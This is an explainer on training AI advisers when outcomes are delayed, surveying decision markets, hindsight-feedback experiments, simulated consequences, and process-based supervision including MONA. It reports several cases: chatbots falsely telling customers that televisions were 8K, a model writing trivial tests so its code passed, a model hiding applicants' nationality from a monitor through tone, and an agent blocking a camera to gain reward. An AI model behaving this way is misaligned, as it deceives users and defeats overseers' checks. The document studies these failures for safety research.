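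A forecaster can reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for each combination of circumstances, such as expansion with and without the order. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, but no studies have shown how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out the circumstance that matters.

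Researchers can use games to test forecasts of effects. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger used Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. A forecaster reads a report on the current state of the game and predicts what will happen later. The researchers can then run the game from the same point with and without one change, which lets them observe a counterfactual they couldn't observe in real life. This can show whether a model answers causal questions better than before, though games, unlike markets, have written rules.

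### Why decision markets need some randomness

Forecasts for options that nobody chooses can't be scored, and this can give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a company will follow the strategy with the higher forecast. A forecaster believes that strategy A has a 70% chance of success and B has a 5% chance. If it reports these figures, the company picks A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21. If it reports 1% for A and 5% for B, the company picks B, which will almost certainly fail, and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.05. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because the company never tries A.

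A *decision market* pays people for forecasts of this kind and uses the forecasts to choose an action. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed that honest forecasting requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. The company also has to divide each score by the probability it gave to the option it chose.

If it follows the higher forecast 95% of the time and the lower one 5% of the time, a score for the less favoured option counts 20 times as much. The expected total is then the sum of the expected scores for both options, whichever one the forecasts favour. In the example, honest forecasts have an expected total of about 0.26. The false forecast for A raises this to about 0.73, so lying no longer helps. If only the forecasts affect the odds, the random choice also removes confounding by the owner's private reasons.

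The drawback is that the company sometimes has to follow the worse strategy. A shop can accept this when choosing a window display, but a company deciding on a merger probably can't. Reducing the chance of following the worse strategy to 0.1% multiplies the scores from those rare cases by 1,000, so a few results dominate the forecaster's training. Each result also still takes just as long to arrive.

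The problem can arise in AI training even if the forecaster does not intend to manipulate anyone. If a developer scores a forecaster only on the strategies that companies adopted, forecasts that steer companies towards predictable failures will score better.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Another approach is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. Ratings given after seeing a real or simulated outcome are called *hindsight feedback*. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the simulated version in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

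Advice can be valued in two ways. *Foresight value* is the benefit the evaluator expects after the conversation. The chatbot can raise it by making the evaluator too optimistic. *Hindsight value* is the expected benefit according to a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the chatbot can't raise hindsight value just by making false claims.

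In each test, a customer had to choose among three options or decline them all. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each option, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and want the cheapest suitable one. Liang and colleagues measured the true utility of the customer's choice as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
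- −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, if it did

A customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable television cost $1,000 would therefore get 0.8.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and old by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer and the world model. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between two chatbot conversations and set aside 1,000 for validation. They used another 1,200 examples for testing. In one version, the simulated customer judged the service right after the conversation. In the other, the customer first learned whether the chosen product met the requirement.

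As training on immediate ratings continued, customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell. The table shows Llama-2-7B's final results in the shopping task after reinforcement learning, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
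| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions were 8K when neither was. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said none of the options had 8K resolution. Training on immediate ratings also lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while training with simulated outcomes raised it.

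Liang and colleagues then tested the Llama-3-8B shopping chatbots on 200 people, using ten scenarios. Half the participants used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service out of 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

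| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the chatbots. This is strong evidence that a simulated outcome can correct a reward when evaluators are overoptimistic.

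The method corrects only the errors that the simulated customer discovers. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a suitable model for $950 and didn't mention another for $770. The customer learned only that the purchase had adjustable racks, so the omission didn't make them dissatisfied.

### How far ahead the simulation has to run

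Someone can check within a minute whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks, but the outcome of a business strategy depends on how customers, competitors and staff react over several years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not capture such multi-stage processes.

Their analysis also shows how much a short simulation can miss. The *discount factor* γ is the weight of next quarter's results relative to this quarter's. If a simulation covers n quarters, the results it leaves out can account for up to γⁿ of the largest possible difference in value between two policies. With a discount of 2% a quarter (γ = 0.98), that share can be as large as 85% after eight simulated quarters, and it takes 114 quarters, or about 28 years, to bring it down to 10%. This is a worst case, and most products do not remain uncertain for that long. But a two-year simulation, like a two-year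 scoring window, still misses anything that happens after two years.

### Simulating effects on society

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to simulate such longer chains of consequences. It uses a language model to predict what might happen if someone followed the advice in a model's answer to a question, then what each of those events might cause, and so on. It labels every event by likelihood, severity and whether it would take days, months or years to happen. It then selects the most likely and serious events, identifies the groups affected and writes feedback from their point of view. The original model uses this feedback to revise its answer, and developers can train it to prefer the revised version.

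Sun and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm that isn't immediately obvious. Their system was over 20% better than the alternatives at recognising these prompts. On three existing sets of safety tests, an AI judge usually preferred the system's answers to those from other methods. With GPT-4o-mini as both adviser and simulator, the system beat a method based on debate among AI systems in 61% of cases on one set and lost in 18%. On another, it won 50% and lost 39%.

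These results show that thinking through consequences can make a model more cautious, but not that the predicted consequences would happen. An AI model wrote the 100 prompts and drafted the likely harms for the human annotators to check, and another model judged the answers. Sun and colleagues found that 71.6% of the errors they examined in the simulated events involved a faulty link between cause and effect, which is what a developer most needs a simulation to get right.

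Sun and colleagues also tried one historical case. A user asked for help designing software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily change a car's engine performance, as Volkswagen's software had done. The first answer helped, but after the simulation predicted an investigation and a public outcry, the revised answer advised against the plan. They had removed the company's name and the date so that the model wouldn't recall the scandal. But the details are distinctive and the scandal is famous, so the model may still have recalled the outcome instead of predicting it.

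### Simulated people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated people with real ones more directly. The researchers gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked them to answer survey questions as those people would. The models matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, a model with this relative accuracy would get 68% right.

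Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested predictions of effects, which are more useful for choosing between actions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between its predicted effects and the real ones was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data.

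This is encouraging for a company that wants to know how people will react to a message. But most of these effects concern what people say in a survey soon after reading something. A public policy or business strategy also depends on what people do over months and how they respond to one another. For example, good simulated answers to a survey about a new tax do not show how many businesses will move abroad three years later.

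### When the adviser and the simulator share a mistake

If the same model gives the advice and simulates the results, the same false assumption may affect both. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that customers stay after a discount ends. It recommends the discount, the simulated customers stay, and the evaluator gives the recommendation a high rating. Training then makes the recommendation more common, although real customers would leave. Running the simulation a thousand times doesn't help, because every run uses the same assumption.

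A simulation can discourage a system from misleading people about facts the simulator can represent correctly, but it can't correct a mistake about the world that both systems share. In the shopping experiment, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. But that chatbot had the correct information in front of it and was learning not to misreport it, so the small drop doesn't show that shared mistakes matter little.

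Using a different model as the simulator helps only if its mistakes are different. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being wrong about how customers will behave. If their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is:

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12%, and with a correlation of 1, it is 20%, so the second model adds no protection. Agreement between related models, whose errors may be correlated, is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, for example, GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on the direction of an election result's effects, but the author knew of no test of how accurate such predictions were.

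Late results can correct the simulator as well as the adviser. If a company finds after 18 months that customers left when a discount ended, the developer can train the simulator on that result, then use it to re-evaluate every current proposal that includes a discount. One failure could therefore improve advice to companies that have never offered a discount.

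## How does process-based evaluation work?

*Process-based evaluation* means judging a system's reasoning or proposed steps on their merits, without waiting for results. An overseer reads a proposal and decides how sensible it is, and the developer trains the system on that judgement. Forecasts and simulations, by contrast, try to predict the outcome.

Process-based evaluation can make correction much faster. In the earlier example, correcting a bad business recommendation took 402 days, of which only 7 were for retraining. If an overseer can recognise the mistake by studying the proposal for 2 days, correction takes 9 days. Mistakes that the overseer can't recognise in advance take as long to correct as before.

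Researchers have used the term "process-based evaluation" for two quite different proposals. One controls how the system reasons, while the other controls what training rewards without restricting the system's reasoning.

### Splitting a task into steps people understand

Ought, a research organisation developing an AI research assistant, proposed building AI systems out of small steps that people understand and supervising each step directly in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022). Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because its modules and deployment plan were well understood.

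Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. A person can demonstrate each of these steps and grade an AI system's attempt at it without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe three ways to build a business adviser:

- An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and favours actions that look good in hindsight.
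- A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. The supervisor has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly.
- An adviser between the two starts from the actions people would choose beforehand, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among those that look equally good.

For a furniture company considering a second shop, the process-based adviser might separately estimate local demand, rent, staffing costs and how long the company could survive poor sales. A supervisor can check the rent today, but will find it harder to check a judgement that depends on all the parts together, such as whether the owner can manage two shops.

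Ought considers the fundamental problem to be how to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and how to keep each part doing its own job during training. MuZero, a game-playing system, has a part that seems to model how the game changes after each move. But its developers trained all the parts together to win, so that part doesn't have to represent the game in a way people can understand.

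### Rewarding a step before anyone knows its result

Holden Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, describes a different method, in which the system thinks for a limited time about what to do next, does it and repeats. Most steps have no effect on training. For a randomly chosen few, the overseer asks the system for several alternative next steps and examines its reasoning. The overseer rates the alternatives on how good they seem, "without knowing how they will turn out", and training makes the preferred kind of step more likely.

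Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first misunderstood Karnofsky's proposal and needed a long exchange with him to understand it. Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023) distinguishes it from Ought's. Suppose an AI system thinks for five hours in a way nobody can follow, then proposes sending a certain email. This would defeat the purpose of Ought's method, which limits the amount of opaque processing within a step. Karnofsky's method allows it, as long as the system had no contact with the outside world during those five hours.

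Byrnes adds that each training update must affect only what the system did since its previous step. Under this rule, if an AI sales agent wins an order by sending a customer a misleading email, the order adds nothing to the agent's reward. Training reinforces the email only if the overseer liked it before the agent sent it.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagreed about how isolated the system has to be. Byrnes imagined a system with internet access that breaks into a website, reads a paid textbook on cutting manufacturing costs and uses it to propose a better first step. By rewarding the proposal, the overseer would also reward the break-in. Byrnes therefore considered isolation during the thinking stage essential. Karnofsky thought it might be enough to stop the system from using a browser and other tools while it generates alternatives for an audit.

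Karnofsky claims only the modest benefit that training doesn't specifically reward dangerous behaviour. At worst, he says, it rewards actions that look better to people than they are.

### How MONA changes reinforcement learning

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into an algorithm, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it. *Approval* is an overseer's advance judgement of how useful an action will be, which the developer uses as a reward.

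Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. Patching works only if someone can tell that the behaviour is bad, and the developer can design a fix and replace the running system before serious damage occurs. Online correction depends on the same conditions.

MONA addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. Suppose an AI adviser first chooses how a company will measure a new product's success and later runs the product launch. An overseer scores the choice of measure, and the chosen measure determines the launch's score.

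| Measure chosen | Overseer's score for the choice | Later score for the launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit after refunds | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Units shipped | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours units shipped, because it trains each action on:

reward now + expected discounted rewards from all later steps

The overseer preferred the other measure, but the high score for the launch outweighs that preference. MONA instead trains each action on:

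reward now + approval

The adviser then learns to choose profit after refunds, because 6 is more than 4 and the launch score no longer affects that choice. Scoring individual steps is not enough by itself. The overseer scored the first step in both cases, but ordinary training still favoured the hack because it also counted later rewards.

To train a language model this way, a developer can adapt an ordinary reinforcement-learning program:

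1. Let the system attempt complete tasks and record what it does.
2. Cut each record into single steps.
3. Give each step its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.
4. Update the model on the separate steps, so that later events can't change an earlier step's score.

The system can still learn to act for the long term, because the overseer cares about the long term. An overseer who expects a market survey to help next year will approve of it now. Byrnes compares the system to an employee who believes, whenever she writes an email, that the world will end as she presses Send and that her boss will then judge the email. She has a reason to write what her boss would consider useful for the project, but no reason to prepare a trick for next week.

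### The theorem about control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues show this difference in a *causal influence diagram*, which has arrows from each action to the things it affects. A system has a *control incentive* over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward used in training.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the system's action at one step affects later situations, and the rewards along the way all count. According to the theorem, the system therefore has a control incentive over every situation and reward from that step until the end of the task. With MONA, it has this incentive only over the current situation, reward and approval.

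The theorem doesn't remove the system's incentive to mislead the overseer who currently gives approval. It also describes only what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out behavior that training doesn't reward. For example, a system may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look useful, then discover how to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove MONA prevents such hacks, but they think a system is much less likely to find one by accident than through training that rewards it.

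### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now old language model, on tasks with two steps. In both, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether rewards from the second step could affect how the model learned to do the first.

In the programming task, the model read a problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues then checked the programs with better tests that they had kept out of training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

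The model given ordinary training scored higher overall on its own tests than the model trained with MONA, but lower on the hidden tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write one trivial test and repeat it ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Both models tried this kind of hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

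The result is harder to apply elsewhere because Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so they did this to leave room for training to improve it. They think the instruction affected how the model explored and learned.

The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any mention of it. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten application. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could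 average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to write more negatively about English applicants. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the model's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only her nationality, to English, its summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities this way greatly reduced that model's score but left the MONA model's score about the same, which is strong evidence that only the model with ordinary training was using nationality.

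The monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment used a simulated grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The system earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the intended solution earned just under 1. The system could earn nearly 2 by first blocking the camera's view with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole.

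Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps counted in training. With MONA, where only the current step counts, the system pushed in one box and stopped. When enough later steps counted, it learned to block the camera. They found the same difference between MONA and ordinary training with a small neural network. When they started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, the network unlearned this behavior. This matters for online correction because a developer may adopt MONA only after discovering a problem.

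Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction task, expecting ordinary training to teach two AI bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up. Their successful experiments show that MONA can stop multi-step reward hacking when it occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary business use.

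### How accurate does approval have to be?

In the programming and loan tasks, approval reflected only a small part of what makes a step useful. In the programming task, for example, the overseer ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, yet MONA still improved the final programs.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the camera task. They calculated the value of each position for a system that follows the intended solution, used these values as perfect approval, and then added random errors of different sizes. The MONA system solved the task less reliably as the errors grew. Counting rewards from a few later steps made up for poor approval, and even with large errors the researchers could choose a number of steps that gave good performance without hacking.

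A developer would have trouble choosing how many steps ahead the system should look. In a version of the task where blocking the camera took more boxes, the system could safely look further ahead. But a developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't tell how many steps they require. The test also used random errors, whereas an overseer's errors may be systematic.

### When approval depends on a simulated result

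In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of a step on what it leads to. They passed each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train, and let it make the loan decision. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The model again learned the hack of conveying nationality through tone, because the untrained copy reacted to the tone and made more decisions that counted as correct. MONA had removed any incentive for the model to cooperate with its own later steps, but the model could still get a higher reward by influencing the copy.

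Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. They list several sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone | Excludes useful steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues | The overseer has to understand why the step helps |
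| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | May correctly predict a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The system may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The system finishes the task in a simulation | The system can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| The system finishes the task in the real world | Training becomes equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

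They expect that approval should in many cases be the overseer's own prediction of how useful a step will be, and they used this kind of approval in the two main language-model comparisons.

The list also shows a problem with using an accurate forecaster as the reward. Suppose an AI adviser proposes a loyalty scheme that will raise reported profit by making refunds hard to claim. A good forecaster asked only about reported profit will predict a high figure, and training on that forecast will reward the scheme. An overseer who has to understand why profit will rise could see that refunds are being obstructed and object.

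### Advance approval or hindsight feedback?

Farquhar and colleagues differ here from Liang and colleagues, who were trying to prevent a different failure. Liang's group found that its shopping chatbots gave better advice when raters saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

The shopping chatbot could mislead a customer in a single conversation by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. MONA would not prevent this, because a customer who believed the claim would approve of the advice. Hindsight feedback exposes the lie when the simulated customer takes the television home. But in the loan task, a simulated decision made things worse, because it rewarded the hidden information about nationality.

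Farquhar and colleagues argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use advance approval and to deal with misleading statements by giving overseers better tools for checking them. I find this convincing for a system that manages a long project and can influence how people measure its success, but less so for an adviser whose claims we can check against known facts in a simulation.

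The disagreement depends mainly on how far a developer trusts the outcome measure. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot couldn't change whether a product met the customer's requirement. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers did not want. If the score had penalised those decisions, looking ahead would have discouraged the hack. A company that uses simulated profit as its measure has to ask whether the simulation is accurate and whether the system could raise profit in ways the company would reject.

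Late results cause a similar problem even when an overseer approves strategies in advance. The overseer can learn from the results, but if an adviser made a failed strategy look successful, the overseer may learn to approve similar ones. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone investigate why a strategy appeared to succeed before the overseer treats it as a good example.

### Hacks within one step and goals beyond it

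MONA does not prevent *single-step reward hacking*, where one bad action earns a high reward by itself. In the programming task, for instance, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are often easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

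This condition is hard to meet for slow decisions. If an AI adviser delivers a five-year strategy in one document, the whole strategy is a single step, and MONA does not protect against a misleading strategy. The developer can ask for smaller steps, but then faces Ought's problem of dividing the strategy into parts that an overseer can judge separately.

Byrnes expects a system trained this way to become good at impressing its auditors. Its explanations might become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false where nobody can check them. He accepts Karnofsky's argument that this is much less dangerous than training a system to seize power. But a company that has to wait two years for results could lose a lot of money on proposals that merely look good. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, ordinary training of a model led evaluators to accept more wrong answers, which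 suggests the risk is real.

Byrnes worries most about how much less capable the method would make the system, but he also objects that the system may still acquire long-term goals. Predicting what will happen helps a system predict what an auditor will approve, because the auditor is also thinking about the future. A system that wants its company to grow, for example, may usually propose steps that the auditor likes, so training would strengthen that desire along with the good proposals. The desire would cause trouble only in an unfamiliar situation where the system could pursue growth in a way that no auditor would accept, and correction would come too late if the first attempt succeeded.

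Karnofsky agrees that this could happen but thinks trouble from training that rewards unintended results is more likely. The disagreement partly reflects different expectations about future AI. Byrnes is writing about systems that learn mainly through reinforcement and plan with an internal model of the world, somewhat as people do, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that a model could pursue a hack that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, for example because earlier training gave it a lasting character. Their two-step tasks could show whether training rewarded a hack but gave a model little opportunity to reveal a goal that extended beyond the task.

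## Can process-based evaluation stay competitive?

A company that trains its AI adviser on an overseer's judgement has to compete with companies that train theirs on results. If this training makes its adviser too much worse, customers will go elsewhere and the method will protect few people. Byrnes thought in 2023 that the method might not worsen the performance of the systems of the time, and might even improve it. He expects the loss of performance to be very large once AI systems are good at working things out for themselves.

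### How an overseer can lose good actions

An overseer knows less about a project than the system that has been working on it. In Byrnes's example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent step, but the overseer can't tell without understanding the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. The overseer has to pick this proposal out of thousands that sound equally reasonable but achieve nothing, because training makes the system aim only for approval.

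Suppose one of 1,000 possible emails would advance the project. The overseer always approves that one but also approves 1% of the others. The overseer would then approve about 11 emails, and training only on approval would not favor the useful one over the other ten or so. Byrnes thinks the overseer would have to redo much of the project to judge the emails well.

Byrnes's argument is weaker for a language model, which has read what engineers usually ask and so doesn't start by choosing among the thousand options at random.

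Exploratory steps are also hard to justify in advance. Suppose an adviser notices something odd in a company's sales figures and wants to spend $10,000 interviewing former customers. If the interviews have a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $200,000, they are worth $20,000 on average. An overseer who hasn't spent weeks with the figures might put the chance at 3%, value the interviews at $6,000 and reject them. Byrnes argues that getting things done depends heavily on this kind of investigation, and that outsiders find it hard to follow.

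Finally, some actions work for reasons that people don't understand. Move 37 in one of the 2016 games between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol is an example. Expert players said their teachers would have punished them for moves like it, but AlphaGo's move was excellent. An overseer who graded moves in advance might have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Byrnes accepts that slow, careful audits with AI help would keep overseers from rejecting some actions like this, though not all.

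AlphaGo could discover such moves because a game of Go ends quickly with a clear winner, and the program could play a huge number of games against itself. A company with a strategy that nobody can explain may have to wait two years to learn whether it worked. The loss from rejecting actions that nobody can explain is therefore easiest to demonstrate where results arrive quickly, which is also where developers have less need for process-based evaluation.

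### When competitors lack outcomes too

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that process-based evaluation can stay competitive on tasks such as predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, setting public policy or planning for an institution. Collecting outcome data for these tasks ranges from expensive to impossible, so a competitor that wants to train on outcomes doesn't have the data either.

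A company that makes 1,000 pricing decisions a day and sees each result the next day collects about 365,000 results a year. A company that advises 200 clients a year on entering new markets, with results two years later, collects none in the first two years and 200 in the third. Ratings may be worse evidence than results, but an overseer who rated ten proposals every working day could produce about 7,500 of them in those three years.

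Ought concedes that a developer can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together for that measure. The parts then stop having a meaning of their own. Early systems for image recognition and language processing were built from separate, understandable parts. Systems trained as a whole worked much better, so they replaced the earlier ones.

Christiano expects similar pressure in software. A developer can evaluate code written by an AI system by reading it along with the system's explanation, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. He thinks running the code is extremely helpful, and becomes more so as the programmer gets more skilled and the reviewer less able to judge the code by reading it. A company that refused to run code before scoring it would probably fall behind.

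A developer can also use a small amount of outcome data without training the whole system on outcomes. In one of Ought's examples, people define what makes a search result trustworthy and relevant, and users' ratings determine only how much weight each criterion gets. A developer could set a business adviser's weights for demand, cost and risk in the same way. Two hundred old market entries might be enough to set those three weights, though far too few to train the whole adviser. Any confounding in those cases would still bias the weights.

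### Training on fast tasks

A competitor without slow outcomes to train on could teach its system to reason on tasks with fast feedback, then use it on tasks with slow feedback. Ngo expects this approach, and he and Christiano debated how well it would work.

Christiano asked why a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes shouldn't also predict well over 1,000. Ngo thought prediction might be a special case, because for most goals a longer period means a different task. Helping someone know more in ten minutes means telling them things, while helping them know more in a year might mean doing original research. Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes has little in common with making money over a year, except in work such as day trading, where market prices show the value of a position immediately.

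But he thought the remaining gap might be small. A month is more than two million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month. If training handles the jump from one second to one month, the jump to two years may need little extra data, and he thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Ngo doubted that slow outcomes would contribute much to improvement. He argued that almost all human improvement comes from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks, because trial and error over years is so slow.

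Measuring time in multiples of the training period can mislead when something barely changes within that period. *The Scale Problem in AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, describes a system that learns only from episodes of a fixed length. The system can work out a long train journey from facts it can learn in short episodes, such as that passengers move with the train. It has trouble with causes that it can't observe or that have negligible effects within one episode. Suppose a habit of overpromising loses a company 0.1% of its remaining customers each day. The company loses 0.7% of its customers in a week, too few to notice among ordinary fluctuations, but 52% in two years.

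Human writing offers a way around this because it already describes what happens over years. One commenter on *The Scale Problem in AI* pointed out that an AI system can learn about political change from a history book. Another thought that some of what a chief executive needs to know would never appear in short episodes, and that the system would therefore have to copy it from people.

The forecasting results support some transfer to new questions, but mostly over months rather than years. Transfer also helps both process-based and outcome-based developers. A process-based developer can take a model that learned to reason on fast tasks and then train it on an overseer's approval, so an outcome-based competitor gains an advantage only if it has a better training signal than approval for the slow tasks. However, if the scoring on the fast tasks was flawed, both developers may start with a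 model that has learned reward hacking.

### Grading steps in mathematics

Most experiments comparing the two approaches use mathematics. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that the two kinds of supervision produced similar numbers of wrong final answers on school-level problems, and that outcome supervision needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback.

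*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. In one experiment, the researchers collected between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem and trained reward models on three kinds of label: a large process reward model's judgment of each step, the same model's judgment of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 new solutions. The one trained on step labels chose best at every amount of data, and the one trained on final-answer checks chose worst.

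Part of that gap may come from solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer wrongly accepts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that its problem set may exaggerate this weakness. The experiment tested how well a model selects among finished solutions. Using the same model as a reward is harder, because the model being trained can learn to produce wrong steps that score well.

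DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave this as one of its reasons for not using process reward models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It also struggled to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labelling gave unsatisfactory results, and labelling by hand was too slow to scale. The company instead trained its reasoning model largely on rewards from simple rules, such as whether a final answer was correct, and the model became one of the best of its time.

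This is strong evidence that training on outcomes can outperform process-based training when a program can check the answer immediately. It is weak evidence about a two-year business strategy, where DeepSeek's method would have no reward to use. But defining and checking a step would still be difficult, and probably more so in business than in mathematics.

### How many examples does each method need?

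*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) showed that final scores can often make up for the lack of step labels, even though step labels seem to contain more information. The learner is given a fixed set of recorded attempts with only the total reward for each, and it searches for step rewards that add up to those totals.

Suppose a project's profit is the sum of two amounts, one that depends on its supplier and one that depends on its advertising campaign. A project with supplier A and campaign X earned 7, one with B and X earned 4, and one with B and Y earned 6. Supplier A is therefore worth 3 more than B, and campaign Y is worth 2 more than X. The best combination is A with Y, which should earn 9, although nobody has tried it or graded any individual step.

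For n records of attempts with H steps each, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order:

H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

C measures how well the records cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a given situation to how often that happens in the records. If the policy is twice as likely to make each of ten independent choices as the records would suggest, C can be as small as 2, even though the policy is 1,024 times as likely to make all ten. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two methods in practice probably comes from the training algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

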